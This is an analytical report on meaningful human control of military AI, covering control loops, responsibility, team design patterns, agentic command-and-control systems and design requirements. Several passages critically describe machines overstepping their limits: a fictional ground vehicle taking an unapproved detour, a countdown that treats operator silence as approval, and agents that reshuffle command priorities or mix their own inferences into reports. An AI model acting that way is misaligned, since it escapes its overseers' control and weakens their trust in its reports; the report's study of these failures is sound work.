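Control through design and control through mission planning depend on each other. Planners who don't know that a sensor fails in fog cannot set sensible limits, and designers who don't know how staff plan a mission may leave out limits that the staff need. Sharing control this way works best for a planned attack on a fixed target. It is harder for a ground robot in a changing street fight, because the robot will meet situations that neither the designers nor the planners considered.

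### TNO's feedback loop

Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), researchers at TNO, have tried to turn the lifecycle idea into a procedure in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*. They describe four nested loops: governance, design, configuration and operation. Each larger loop sets conditions for the smaller ones. For example, laws and principles shape the design, and the design determines which limits a user can set before a mission. Experience also feeds back to the larger loops, so an incident in the field can lead to a new setting, a new design or even a new rule.

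The procedure starts with a team that may include lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and campaigners, all with the authority to decide. They assess the unintended harm that one system could cause in one context. They then write down the mission's goals and the values at stake, and choose how to express these to the machine. A set of rules may be enough for a predictable system in a confined setting, such as the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun. Harder cases may need a "harm model", a mathematical approximation of the goals and values. After testing, perhaps in simulation, the team judges whether meaningful human control exists. If so, the system can go into use, with periodic checks.

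Elands and colleagues illustrate this with a UN compound in a country at civil war. Dozens of small drones carrying grenades are approaching, and so are refugees on foot. The commander uses live pictures from an observation drone to shoot down only the attacking drones that are not above the refugees. When the pictures stop, she can keep firing and risk hitting refugees, cease fire and let the drones through, or switch the defence to fully automatic. She chooses the automatic mode, which is less accurate than a skilled operator but still receives data from the observation drone. Its designers have programmed it not to attack drones above people.

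The commander is deciding in real time to rely on earlier decisions, which is reasonable because she knows what the automatic mode is designed to avoid. But the example also exposes a weakness in the scheme, since the fallback to human control doesn't work here in the conditions that would make it necessary. Elands and colleagues say that the operator must take over if the machine's model doesn't cover the situation. The commander used the automatic mode because she could no longer see the refugees, so if the model fails too, she has to take over without the information she needs.

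According to the proposal, no established body can judge whether the team represents everyone it should, and complex systems in complex situations still need much more research. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues develop the idea further by replacing the configuration loop with a development loop and making configuration part of operation. They argue that discussions often neglect the time between building a system and using it, when people can adapt it to a particular deployment, and that methods for doing so are lacking. They also want to stop developers from settling moral questions by accident, for instance when a programmer has to decide how much weight to give a value because the design doesn't specify it.

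Heijnen and colleagues list fifteen methods and functions and give the delay between a person's act of control and the behaviour it affects. The delay is more than a day for eleven of them, including choosing training data, training soldiers and fencing off the machine's workplace. Two take between ten seconds and a day, such as planning a mission together with the AI. Only two work within ten seconds: taking over the machine remotely, and adjusting its level of automation to the situation and the operator's workload. The list is only a sample, so the proportions prove little, but anyone who looked only at the operator's screen would miss most of these methods.

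### The problem of many hands

Spreading control over many people may leave nobody responsible, because it may be impossible to attribute an outcome to any one of them. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis with 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. A pilot who drops a GPS-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and other people chose the coordinates and estimated the civilian harm. When a system uses AI, its developers, its testers and the people who selected the data also contribute to the outcome. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* argues that distributing agency in this way raises foundational operational, ethical and legal challenges, and that it is a mistake to treat them as straightforward problems to solve.

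The engineers propose assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. For each method that a project uses, Heijnen and colleagues want it to be clear who takes part and what that person must do, rather than giving each profession a standard share. People who develop a method have to explain its limits, and people who choose to apply it are accountable for the consequences in that setting. This would prevent many arguments, but it can miss failures that arise from how the parts are combined. In the example with the two robots, the designer, the radio engineer and the operator could all have done their jobs properly. The person at fault is whoever gave one operator two robots without testing the arrangement, and a list of duties will cover that person only if it includes integration.

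The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose a minimum condition called tracing. It must be possible to trace what a system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understood its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects. If no such person exists, the force should not use the system. But the condition is weak if one engineer can satisfy it while the commander understands neither the system nor their own responsibility for it. It would be more useful if it applied separately to every important decision.

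Armed forces have long held commanders responsible for their units. *Meaningful Human Command* argues that the use of an autonomous weapon always results from a chain of human decisions, so a chain of responsibility always exists. That is true, but an investigator still has to find out which link failed. In 2015, American forces mistakenly bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, attribute the attack to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to identify the target positively. The problem of many hands clearly existed before AI, and the chain of command didn't prevent this attack.

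### Commanding a machine

Madison and colleagues describe two kinds of briefing that help American commanders control their subordinates. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent to show they understand them. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out their tasks, and the commander can correct the plan. Commanders have never controlled their subordinates' every move, but these briefings, together with training, rules of engagement and reports from the field, give them control that Madison and colleagues call "acceptable, albeit not absolute". This control broke down in the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, when units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings and an American aircraft attacked a unit of US Marines by mistake.

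*Meaningful Human Command* would extend this relationship to machines. The chapter credits Devitt with introducing the term in 2023. Devitt had proposed "advance control directives", which set out what an autonomous system may do in various scenarios. The idea came from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. The later chapter gives the machine more freedom, letting it choose how to carry out the commander's intent. Accountability then rests on the controls and norms of the whole team rather than on one person's ability to override the machine.

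A fictional rescue shows how this might work. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander instead uses an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal, and send a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time.

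Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3% and is within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through, once contact returns. The soldier reaches the hospital.

The chapter presents the detour as mission command working properly, and a good human subordinate might well have done the same. But the commander never said what the vehicle should do if it needed to report and had no signal. Prior control is meant to cover this kind of contingency, and one more sentence in the order would have done so. Instead, the vehicle acted on its interpretation of the commander's intent. The commander's later approval cannot show that the vehicle was under control when it took the detour, because the commander could just as easily have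 disapproved.

The chapter also relies too much on fiction for its argument. Bunker had earlier found that machines could only partly meet several principles of mission command, including shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative. The chapter changes these ratings to yes, with qualifications in two cases, based largely on the fictional rescue. In the story, the vehicle understands its orders because the writers decided that it would. They accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines, and that shared understanding between people and machines remains an open research problem. Meaningful human command is a plausible way to organise prior control, but it still needs evidence that real machines can interpret intent as well as the fictional one did.

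### Extending a user's will

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch, even if the weapon does not understand their intent. In Wood's view, machines carry out processes and do not make decisions. A machine extends its user's will, and is under meaningful human control, if the user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to set suitable limits. Wood borrows Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that people need to be in the policy loop.

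Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibrations to identify targets. It can tell a tank from a car, but it may mistake a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle for a tank. A competent user can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user can also require all the sensors to agree, or switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground makes it useless. Wood says that if the weapon still hits a bulldozer, the user was in control and had accepted a risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that may contain civilians.

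This account conflicts with another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. They conclude that autonomous weapons are likely to fail this condition. Wood replies that a thermostat's owner controls it even though it cannot respond to a moral reason for warming an office, such as a visit from a colleague with a medical condition. International law also does not require a weapon to respond to reasons.

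The thermostat example shows that people can control a device that doesn't understand their reasons. But Wood also says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it criminally. In that usage, "meaningful" adds very little to "control". NATO's working description requires people to make informed choices that can prevent undesired effects, and the blind shooter cannot do that. Wood is describing control over the weapon, whereas the engineers want control over its effects.

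Wood accepts that users will need more precautions as the time between launch and impact grows. With the anti-tank weapon, that need can increase suddenly. If it launches at two in the morning and switches off an hour later, the assumption that farmers are asleep is fairly safe. If it is still searching at six, the first tractors may be out. Because the risk of a mistake hardly changes for hours and then jumps, the time limit matters more here than any improvement to the sensors, and a planner who assumed a steady increase would badly misjudge the risk.

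Wood acknowledges that the argument assumes competent users who act in good faith, and that it excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. Wood defends the assumption of good faith by arguing that no rule would restrain people who ignore rules. However, many users mean to follow the rules but are careless. For example, a hurried staff may copy the previous day's limits into a new mission.

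Wood is more worried about software that only gives advice. Even if a person decides on every strike, such software may weaken their judgment, because its recommendation comes first and affects all their later thinking. People who defer to it have given up their will to the machine, though Wood adds that good design and training can prevent this. An officer in the loop may therefore have less control than one who launches a weapon that nobody can recall.

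Wood calls this a difference in kind, but the two cases can overlap. A planner may take both an autonomous weapon's search area and its target list from the same advisory software. If the planner accepts them without thinking, the weapon will carry out a decision that no person really made.

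## Five patterns for dividing control between people and machines

A soldier who steers a drone by hand has to know what is in front of it now, while an officer who launches a weapon that nobody can call back has to know what it is likely to meet in the next few hours. To keep both in control, designers must decide early how people and machines will share the work and what each arrangement requires of the people.

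A team design pattern is a reusable description of how a team divides tasks and control between people and machines. A typical pattern combines a simple diagram with a list of requirements, advantages and drawbacks. In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*, van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues proposed a library of these patterns because the behaviour of a mixed team arises from how its members interact, so a capable machine may still work poorly in a team. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) suggests that headquarters staffs could use such patterns to modernise their procedures. The five patterns below come from the 2025 paper by van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass.

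### Control while the machine acts

In the first pattern, real-time control, the machine immediately does exactly what a person tells it. Control depends on situation awareness, which is the person's accurate grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Van Diggelen and colleagues include moral and legal facts in this, such as who an action will affect and how those people would regard it. Their example is a small reconnaissance drone whose single operator must weigh the mission against the privacy of the people below. An operator who sees the drone's height and route but doesn't notice that it is over a school playground has only part of the necessary situation awareness.

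This pattern covers both operators who steer the machine and supervisors who let it run and step in when necessary. In either case, control fails if the link drops or the person is overloaded. Someone who is steering notices a frozen picture at once, but a supervisor may not have looked at it for ten minutes.

In distributed real-time control, several people share work that is too much for one person. This depends on distributed situation awareness, in which each member knows part of the situation and the group as a whole knows all of it. The Reaper, a large armed drone, is an example. Its pilot and sensor operator sit together at a ground station, and a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst often join them remotely. The aircraft still only follows commands. Van Diggelen and colleagues say its designers took care to preserve this kind of control, and point to the crew's training,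 the sharp video and the reliable satellite link. Those are good conditions for control, but they don't show that a crew had it on any particular mission.

This pattern can fail even when the team as a whole knows everything that matters. If the analyst knows that a family has moved into a compound but the pilot doesn't, the pilot may still release the weapon. Poor communication also contributed to the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital. Testers should therefore check whether the team has the information and whether it reaches the right person in time.

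### Control before the machine acts

In the prior-control pattern, a person gives the machine a precise plan, and the machine carries it out without reporting back. Control depends on anticipatory awareness, the person's ability to foresee situations the machine may meet after deployment. This means imagining events that there is no current sign of. Situation awareness also involves some prediction, but it extrapolates from current events, for example to estimate where a moving car will be in ten seconds.

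Van Diggelen and colleagues use the Harpy as their example. A person specifies a radar signature, and the munition circles for up to two hours and attacks a radar that matches it. The user's job is easier because the time limit means nobody has to predict the situation more than two hours ahead, and because the Harpy's designers did not intend it for highly unpredictable places such as cities.

They illustrate failure with a drone that photographs a village from low altitude on a route that avoids sacred buildings. If a funeral procession crosses the route and nobody has given an instruction for that, the planner may have lost control. In their account, the planner had control if the mental model behind the instructions matched what the drone encountered. Taken literally, this makes control partly a matter of luck. Two planners could give the same instructions with equal care, and only one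 would have been in control, because the other's flight coincided with a funeral. A careless planner could also count as having been in control if nothing unexpected happened. It would be better to judge whether the planner had good reasons for expecting what the drone would encounter, and to use the outcome as evidence about that.

In goal-based control, the person gives the machine a goal and the machine selects the actions. This helps when specifying the right actions beforehand is impossible or would take too long. The person needs anticipatory awareness and system understanding, which here means knowing how the machine turns a goal into actions in different circumstances. A driver who types a destination into a navigation system has enough of both, because the driver knows that roads lead there and that the system respects basic traffic rules. The driver doesn't need to know how the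 software works.

The military example is the fictional weapon in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to warn about autonomous weapons. Swarms of tiny drones find and kill political opponents using photographs of their faces. The operator would have to know how the drones handle bystanders, lookalikes and partly hidden faces. Van Diggelen and colleagues think an operator is unlikely to know this, and they judge the weapon insufficiently controllable. They also reject the argument that an operator could rely on the manufacturer and the certifying agency, because both are too far from the event to know its circumstances. Their only successful example is the navigation system, so they have yet to show goal-based control working in a military case with moral stakes.

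### Human-machine teaming

In the last pattern, people and machines coordinate when they need to and work apart when they can, without anyone steering the machine continuously or sending it off for good. The machine has to take account of what its partners know, communicate suitably and manage the points where their tasks depend on each other. The people share in the work and stay ready to step in, which takes much less effort than steering.

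Control then depends on justified team trust, a person's well-founded confidence that the team's people and machines will do the right things, coordinate when necessary and pursue the right goals. This trust grows gradually as the team works together. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) helps explain it with Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether a partner is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system may reliably hit vehicles without ever checking for civilians nearby. Soldiers who have seen a robot find victims on fifty missions have good reason to trust its performance, but they may never have seen it face a moral problem.

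Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots clearing a building. The soldiers hold back while the robots scout. One robot detects a hidden compartment, and the other uses thermal imaging to find an insurgent in a closet. The soldiers then arrest the insurgent. The scouting is useful, but the scenario hardly tests the pattern, because the robots are right and the soldiers make the choices that matter. In a harder version, a robot would lose contact in the cellar and find a frightened family with a rifle. Control fails if the soldiers trust a robot more than its record justifies, or if they lose track of what it is doing and can't take back control. The researchers called the pattern "a dot on the horizon" and judged that control based on it was not yet feasible.

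### Twenty-seven combinations and a rule for choosing

The patterns come from three design choices. People can control the machine's actions, its goal, or the team's joint activity. They can do so in real time, in advance or, in teaming, whenever the team needs to coordinate. The controller can be one person, several people, or people and machines together. With three options for each choice, there are 27 combinations.

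| Pattern | What is controlled | When | By whom | Mental state needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | Actions | As the machine acts | One person | Situation awareness |
| 2. Distributed real-time | Actions | As the machine acts | Several people | Distributed situation awareness |
| 3. Prior | Actions | In advance | One person | Anticipatory awareness |
| 4. Goal-based | Goal | In advance | One person | Anticipatory awareness and system understanding |
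| 5. Human-machine teaming | Joint activity | When the team needs to coordinate | People and machines | Justified team trust |

Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the five patterns are somewhat arbitrary, and say they chose them to cover the most debated military systems. Other combinations are already in use. With a car's lane assist, driver and car both turn the wheel in real time, and an operator who sets waypoints for a ship controls its goals in real time. Surprisingly, the five patterns omit prior control by several people, which is how military staffs usually plan. Such control can fail because nobody foresaw a problem, or because somebody did but never told the person who wrote the instructions.

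As a general rule, designers need a compelling reason to use a higher-numbered pattern. Higher patterns generally require more complicated systems. They can also worsen the problem of many hands, and someone who only set a goal can more easily blame the machine for how it pursued that goal. The familiar reasons for wanting machines that operate without human steering, such as jamming or a fast tempo, can justify a higher pattern. High risk and an unpredictable setting count against one.

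Even under the rule, real-time control is not the best pattern everywhere, because each pattern removes one demand and creates another. Real-time control requires a communications link but little foresight. Prior control works without a link, but only in a predictable environment. The numbers are only a rough guide to difficulty, so designers would do better to compare the demands directly. Prior control has the higher number, yet a munition that waits for one radar signature is in some ways simpler than a Reaper with a satellite link and a crew of four.

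They will also have to agree on how risky or morally sensitive a task is. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed twelve experts in fields including the military, engineering and philosophy, whose understandings of meaningful human control overlapped but also varied. The researchers turned the answers into a map for designers, based on ideas such as how autonomous and how destructive a system is.

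### Choosing a pattern for a tunnel

The following case is invented. After an explosion, a rescue team wants to send a search robot into a service tunnel where people may be injured. Radio works only as far as a bend in the tunnel. The robot walks at half a metre per second, has an hour of battery life and carries a camera and a loudspeaker.

The team should start with real-time control and ask whether there is a compelling reason to give it up. A cable, or a second robot relaying the signal from the bend, might maintain the link. Suppose rubble would snag the cable and there is no second robot. Distributed control wouldn't help either, because the extra operators would all see the same blank screen.

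Prior control suits part of the job. Maintenance staff have drawings of the tunnel, so the team can tell the robot to keep to the main passage, open no doors, stop two metres short of anyone it finds and play a recorded message. But the explosion may have brought down part of the roof, and a list of exact movements would fail at the first fallen beam. For the route, the team should therefore give the robot a goal, such as reaching the far end by any passable way. They should also restrict it to going around piles of rubble, not over them, because somebody may be lying underneath.

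Some situations will still not fit the orders, and the robot can then walk back to the bend to ask for instructions. From 120 metres beyond the bend, the round trip takes eight minutes, plus the time people need to decide. Three such trips would use 24 minutes of the battery's hour. The team should therefore settle the likely questions beforehand and save the walk for the rare ones. For example, the team should decide beforehand whether the robot stays with a bleeding casualty or fetches help, because that question is likely to arise and the casualty may not survive an eight-minute delay.

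The team ends up with real-time control as far as the bend, prior control of how the robot treats people beyond it, and goal-based control of the route. If the team cannot say what the robot should do when it finds somebody, they should find a radio relay or keep the robot out rather than give it a vaguer goal. They would probably have to keep an armed robot out anyway, since it is very hard to write an instruction that separates a trapped civilian from a hiding fighter.

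### Patterns for moral tasks

The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues contains an earlier set of ten patterns, based on the distinction between moral and non-moral tasks. In the simplest, a machine does a non-moral task alone, or a person does a moral task alone. In others, a person does a moral task with a machine's help, such as software that estimates civilian harm, or monitors a machine's work in case it raises moral questions.

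The last of these becomes useful when the designers also specify what happens if a moral question comes up. In the handover pattern, a drone surveys an area at low altitude by itself until its operator notices civilians. The operator then takes over and decides whether to stay low for a thorough inspection or climb to protect people's privacy. In another version, the operator decides before launch that the drone may not fly low over civilians, so no handover is needed. In one variant, several people set the limits, and in another, a person decides again at the last moment.

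A handover works only if the operator is watching, free to act and informed. These conditions are hard to meet for someone responsible for several machines, and soldiers in a virtual-reality trial warned against making people approve too many of a robot's activities. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore include a pattern in which the machine detects that a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person.

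The machine's ability to recognise morally sensitive situations determines which questions a person sees. Suppose a drone films 1,000 scenes, of which 20 are morally sensitive. Its software flags 90% of the sensitive scenes and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so the operator gets 18 correct flags and 49 false ones. Because nearly three in four flags are false, the operator may start to dismiss them. Two sensitive scenes also go unnoticed. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but usually miss more sensitive scenes. Choosing the setting is therefore a moral decision, and the designers should make it knowingly.

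People may also dislike leaving this sorting to a machine. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports an experiment in which moral trust and meaningful human control were higher when the software allocating decisions was less autonomous. Participants took back more decisions when the software explained the possible consequences.

The most disputed pattern is the artificial moral agent, a machine that uses a computational model of morality to make moral decisions itself. The drone would work out for itself, without a briefing, how high to fly over a village. Some critics think this is incompatible with meaningful human control, because the machine makes the decision. A machine that cannot feel grief or regret may also be only simulating morality. Van Diggelen and colleagues say the technology is in its infancy, but they partly defend it. They argue that if all the values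 in the model come from people, the machine's decisions might count as indirectly human-controlled. For very capable machines in complicated settings, this might be the only feasible kind of prior control.

That defence is too broad, because people choose the criteria in almost any software. The makers of the drones in *Slaughterbots* could also claim indirect control. It matters more whether somebody could foresee how the machine would apply its values in this village. Goal-based control already requires that foresight, and a moral model makes it harder to achieve because values such as privacy leave more room for interpretation than a destination does.

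### Supervision or teaming

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that teaming is a better basis for control than supervision when the AI uses foundation models (large models that are trained on vast datasets and can do many kinds of task). They start with problems that supervisors had before such models existed. People with little to do lose situation awareness, and the US Army admitted after an investigation that operators of its Patriot air-defence missiles commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. A fixed division of tasks stops working when the surroundings change. Automation bias grows after a long run of good results. Designers also tend to have supervisors watch for technical faults more than for legal or ethical ones.

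Foundation models make supervision harder. They process too much data too quickly for a person to check, and they cannot reliably detect their own limits. They can also respond differently to the same input, so an operator has trouble knowing what counts as abnormal behaviour. Tsamados and colleagues call supervision "negative control" because, in their view, the person acts only to correct errors. They prefer "positive control", in which people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout.

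They give four requirements for teaming. Team members must share a picture of the task and of each other's roles and limits, tell each other about changes such as a fault or a loss of confidence, be able to commit to an action when others depend on it, and develop conventions by working together. Commitment helps with control because it makes faults visible. If a robot has committed to waiting at a door and walks through it, the soldiers know immediately that something is wrong.

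The criticism of supervision is convincing, but it doesn't show that teaming will work better. A model that cannot detect its own limits cannot alert its teammates to them, and one whose behaviour varies from run to run will be bad at keeping commitments. Tsamados and colleagues accept some of this, and regard the shared picture as probably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet. They also cite O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, most of which used laboratory simulations and games. They think supervision may return as the main approach if AI developers move to more predictable designs.

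Their definition of supervision is also rather narrow. In the five-step account they take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. A supervisor who plans and instructs well does much more than correct errors, and may not need the machine to be a teammate.

Designers can also mix arrangements within one system. In *Designing by Degree*, Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) made two sets of screens for controlling a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the software proposed tasks and the person chose among them. In the other, the person set goals and could overrule the software only after it had begun to act. Neither of the two naval experts consulted preferred one set throughout, so the researchers combined them. In the combined design, the software did most of the work of gathering and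 interpreting information, and a person approved safety-critical actions. Two further experts also preferred different levels of automation for different steps. Four experts are too few to be conclusive. The researchers also warn of "mode confusion", in which operators misunderstand who is in control.

A more serious weakness is that their "human-approved" mode lets the software carry out a safety-critical action when a visible countdown runs out, even if the operator has not answered. The Reaper in Trabucco's scenario fired for the same reason. Silence can mean that the operator is overwhelmed, so it shouldn't count as approval. Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous, since a ship may be hit by a missile it could have shot down. People should decide in advance what happens for each kind of action if nobody answers, and should not describe an automatic action as approved.

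### AI agents and the teaming pattern

Van Diggelen and colleagues judged the teaming pattern infeasible because the most advanced AI of the time was only beginning to show elementary team behaviour. They acknowledged some progress with language models, but the 2023 study they cited on how well those models reason about other people's thoughts is now old. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

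The kind of agent Richard and colleagues analyse can break up a task, delegate parts of it to other agents, choose which sources to consult and remember earlier sessions. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of agents in organisations, found an agent that shared initiative and evaluative judgement with the people it worked with. Much of the behaviour the teaming pattern requires therefore exists, and the harder problem now is how people can justify trusting it.

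Richard and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Its growing memory also changes how it behaves, but nobody repeats the tests because the software hasn't changed. In another scenario, an agent changes the priorities of several levels of command, and an outside observer can't tell whether it is responding to new intelligence or has misunderstood the commander.

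A third agent moves units so often that officers approve almost everything it recommends. Their approval rate would be high whether the agent was reliable or they had stopped checking. Richard and colleagues want forces to record when officers reject a recommendation and why, which would help distinguish these two cases.

Human teammates change too, and their colleagues learn to allow for it. But justified team trust assumes that past missions are good evidence about the next one. If an agent's memory, tools and helpers change in service, that evidence weakens with age, while a long run of successes may make people trust the agent more. Richard and colleagues reached their conclusions by comparing the properties of agents with 240 documented test practices, not by running trials. They left how to test human supervision to later research. The danger is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured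 it in a command post.

They think testers may be able to support narrower claims, such as that an agent is fit for one limited role under stated conditions. Trust could be equally specific. A staff might have good reason to let an agent collect reports on fuel and ammunition, but not yet to let it decide which unit gets the supplies.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers think the language of teaming is dangerous. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's plea to stop portraying machines as teammates and to talk about powerful tools, or "supertools". On this view, "teammate" suggests shared goals and shared agency, which makes it unclear who is responsible. Brookings similarly argues that saying a system "decided" makes responsibility look vaguer than saying a company configured, tested and deployed it despite known limitations.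 Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects that talk of collaboration hides the people whose work went into the AI. In a military system, those people include developers and testers whom an investigator may need to find.

According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, accountability in teams relies on members who care about their reputation and can feel shame. A robot, unlike a soldier, will not have to face the teammates it has let down.

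It is less clear that people who work with AI shift responsibility onto it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. Each participant considered a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as that member. The researchers' explanation is that people see an AI as less autonomous and so hold the human responsible.

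The result is evidence against the fear that people will simply blame the machine, but it doesn't show that the word "teammate" is harmless, because the experiments compared an AI partner with a human partner, not an AI called a teammate with the same AI called a tool. The experiments also involved bank loans, which are very different from combat. And more blame for the human doesn't necessarily mean better accountability, since the participants accepted responsibility for a mistake they had no reason to think was theirs. An operator who does the same after an attack may be serving as a moral crumple zone.

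Wood replies to the critics by suggesting that people who work with autonomous systems should see themselves as "handlers", like those who work with dogs, and not as "users". A handler trains with the dog, learns its limits and answers for what it does, even though the dog acts by itself. This keeps the useful part of the team idea, that working together takes practice and trust, and leaves responsibility with the person. The comparison has limits because, unlike a dog, an autonomous system can change overnight with a software update. Wood also treats it as a starting point and hopes that people will eventually see these systems as collaborators. That seems a step backwards, since the main attraction of the idea is that the handler is clearly responsible.

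"Tool" can mislead people as well. A person starts each action of an ordinary tool and sets its limits, so an officer who thinks of an AI agent as a tool may not expect it to change its priorities overnight. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" for a machine that does work and helps others do it, and applies the idea to missile defence, among other uses.

A better label than "team" would not establish who is responsible for a particular decision. Designers can keep using "team" to describe how people and machines coordinate, provided that orders and procedures name the responsible person. Naming that person may also improve the decision. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that greater skill with AI does not reliably reduce automation bias, but making people accountable for their performance or accuracy did.

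## Turning human control into design requirements

An order can name the officer responsible for a drone, but the company that builds the drone needs to know what the drone must do to keep that officer in control. A contractor can build, and a ministry can test, a requirement such as "The drone shall send an alert at least 63 seconds before it reaches a village." "The operator shall have meaningful human control" is too vague, because no test could show that the drone had failed to meet it. Engineers turn a general requirement like this into testable ones in five steps.

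| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Task and context analysis | Experts' knowledge of the mission, its tools and its surroundings | Scenarios that show who decides what, when and with what information |
| Analysis of values and moral risks | The scenarios, and the views of people the system may affect | A list of the moments when values conflict |
| Allocation of functions | The tasks, the conflicts, and the abilities of people and machines | A division of work and authority |
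| Interdependence analysis | The division of work, task by task | What each partner must be able to see, predict and change in the other |
| Interface requirements | These needs, and interviews with users | Testable statements about displays, alerts and controls |

In practice the steps overlap. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn in their 2023 chapter that no checklist or one-way sequence can capture design for human control. After soldiers in the virtual-reality trial complained about approving too many of a robot's activities, the researchers added a requirement for the next round of design, to limit how much soldiers and robots have to communicate.

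### Tasks, settings and values

Engineers begin by studying the work, and many use cognitive work analysis, a set of methods for describing what constrains a job, including its tools, procedures and surroundings. With help from experts in the field, they write scenarios and ask who makes each moral decision, when, and under what time pressure. Some scenarios must show things going wrong. For example, Van Diggelen and colleagues included a robot out of the soldiers' sight and a robot that had lost its network connection.

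In a hypothetical case, one operator supervises a surveillance drone on a route past a village. A normal flight gives the operator little to do, so an engineer learns more from a flight on which people fill the village street or a second drone needs attention at the same time.

The team then lists the values at stake and looks for the points in each scenario where those values conflict. For this drone, one such point is the edge of the village, where flying low may reveal an ambush but also means filming families in their yards. Soldiers, ethicists and people who can speak for civilians should take part in this step, and the scenario must be vivid enough for them to understand what would be lost with each choice.

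*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) recommends using a value hierarchy to turn values into design requirements. The drone's hierarchy might have privacy at the top. The next level would be a more specific rule that nobody films residents at close range unless a person has judged it necessary. The bottom level would be a design requirement that the drone may not cross the village boundary below 150 metres without its operator's approval. A designer who later wants to drop the approval step can trace it up the hierarchy to see which value would suffer.

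People discussing human control may use the same words to mean different things. To measure this, researchers interviewed twelve experts using the repertory grid technique, which comes from personality psychology, and drew up a map for designers from the interviews. Four experts worked in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military. Each considered eight systems, ranging from an ordinary car to a program that spreads false stories on social media. The interviewer picked three systems at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control and how the third differed. Each answer gave a scale, such as from continuous control to control in advance, on which the expert rated all eight systems from 1 to 5.

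The twelve experts came up with 156 scales, and the researchers sorted 111 of them into shared ideas. The most common were autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and whether a system has a physical body, but no idea came up in every interview. The average overlap between two experts was about 0.18, roughly the score for two people who each name ten ideas and share three. Even when experts used the same idea, their ratings could differ widely, especially for trust, training and moral sensitivity.

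The researchers' map separates mission requirements, design choices and the consequences of those choices. For example, a mission that must stay hidden allows little radio traffic. This gives the designer a reason to choose more autonomy, which affects how much the operator knows about the situation. The map can help a mixed team notice these connections early. It is a weak basis for a standard vocabulary, though, because only one of the twelve experts came from the military and the researchers had to judge which scales meant the same thing.

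### Where the machine may act

The study of moral risks may show that a machine is acceptable in one place and not in another. Car engineers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated driving system can work, which they call its operational design domain. A person has to drive outside that domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a moral operational design domain, which also covers what the system ought to do. They point out that a hammer can be used as a weapon, but its acceptable use is driving nails.

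Van Diggelen and colleagues use the same term for the conditions in which a system, as designed, acts in a morally acceptable way. Their example is the Goalkeeper, an anti-missile gun that defends ships. Crews let it fire by itself only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. In a crowded harbour the gun might work just as well technically, but its debris could kill people on shore.

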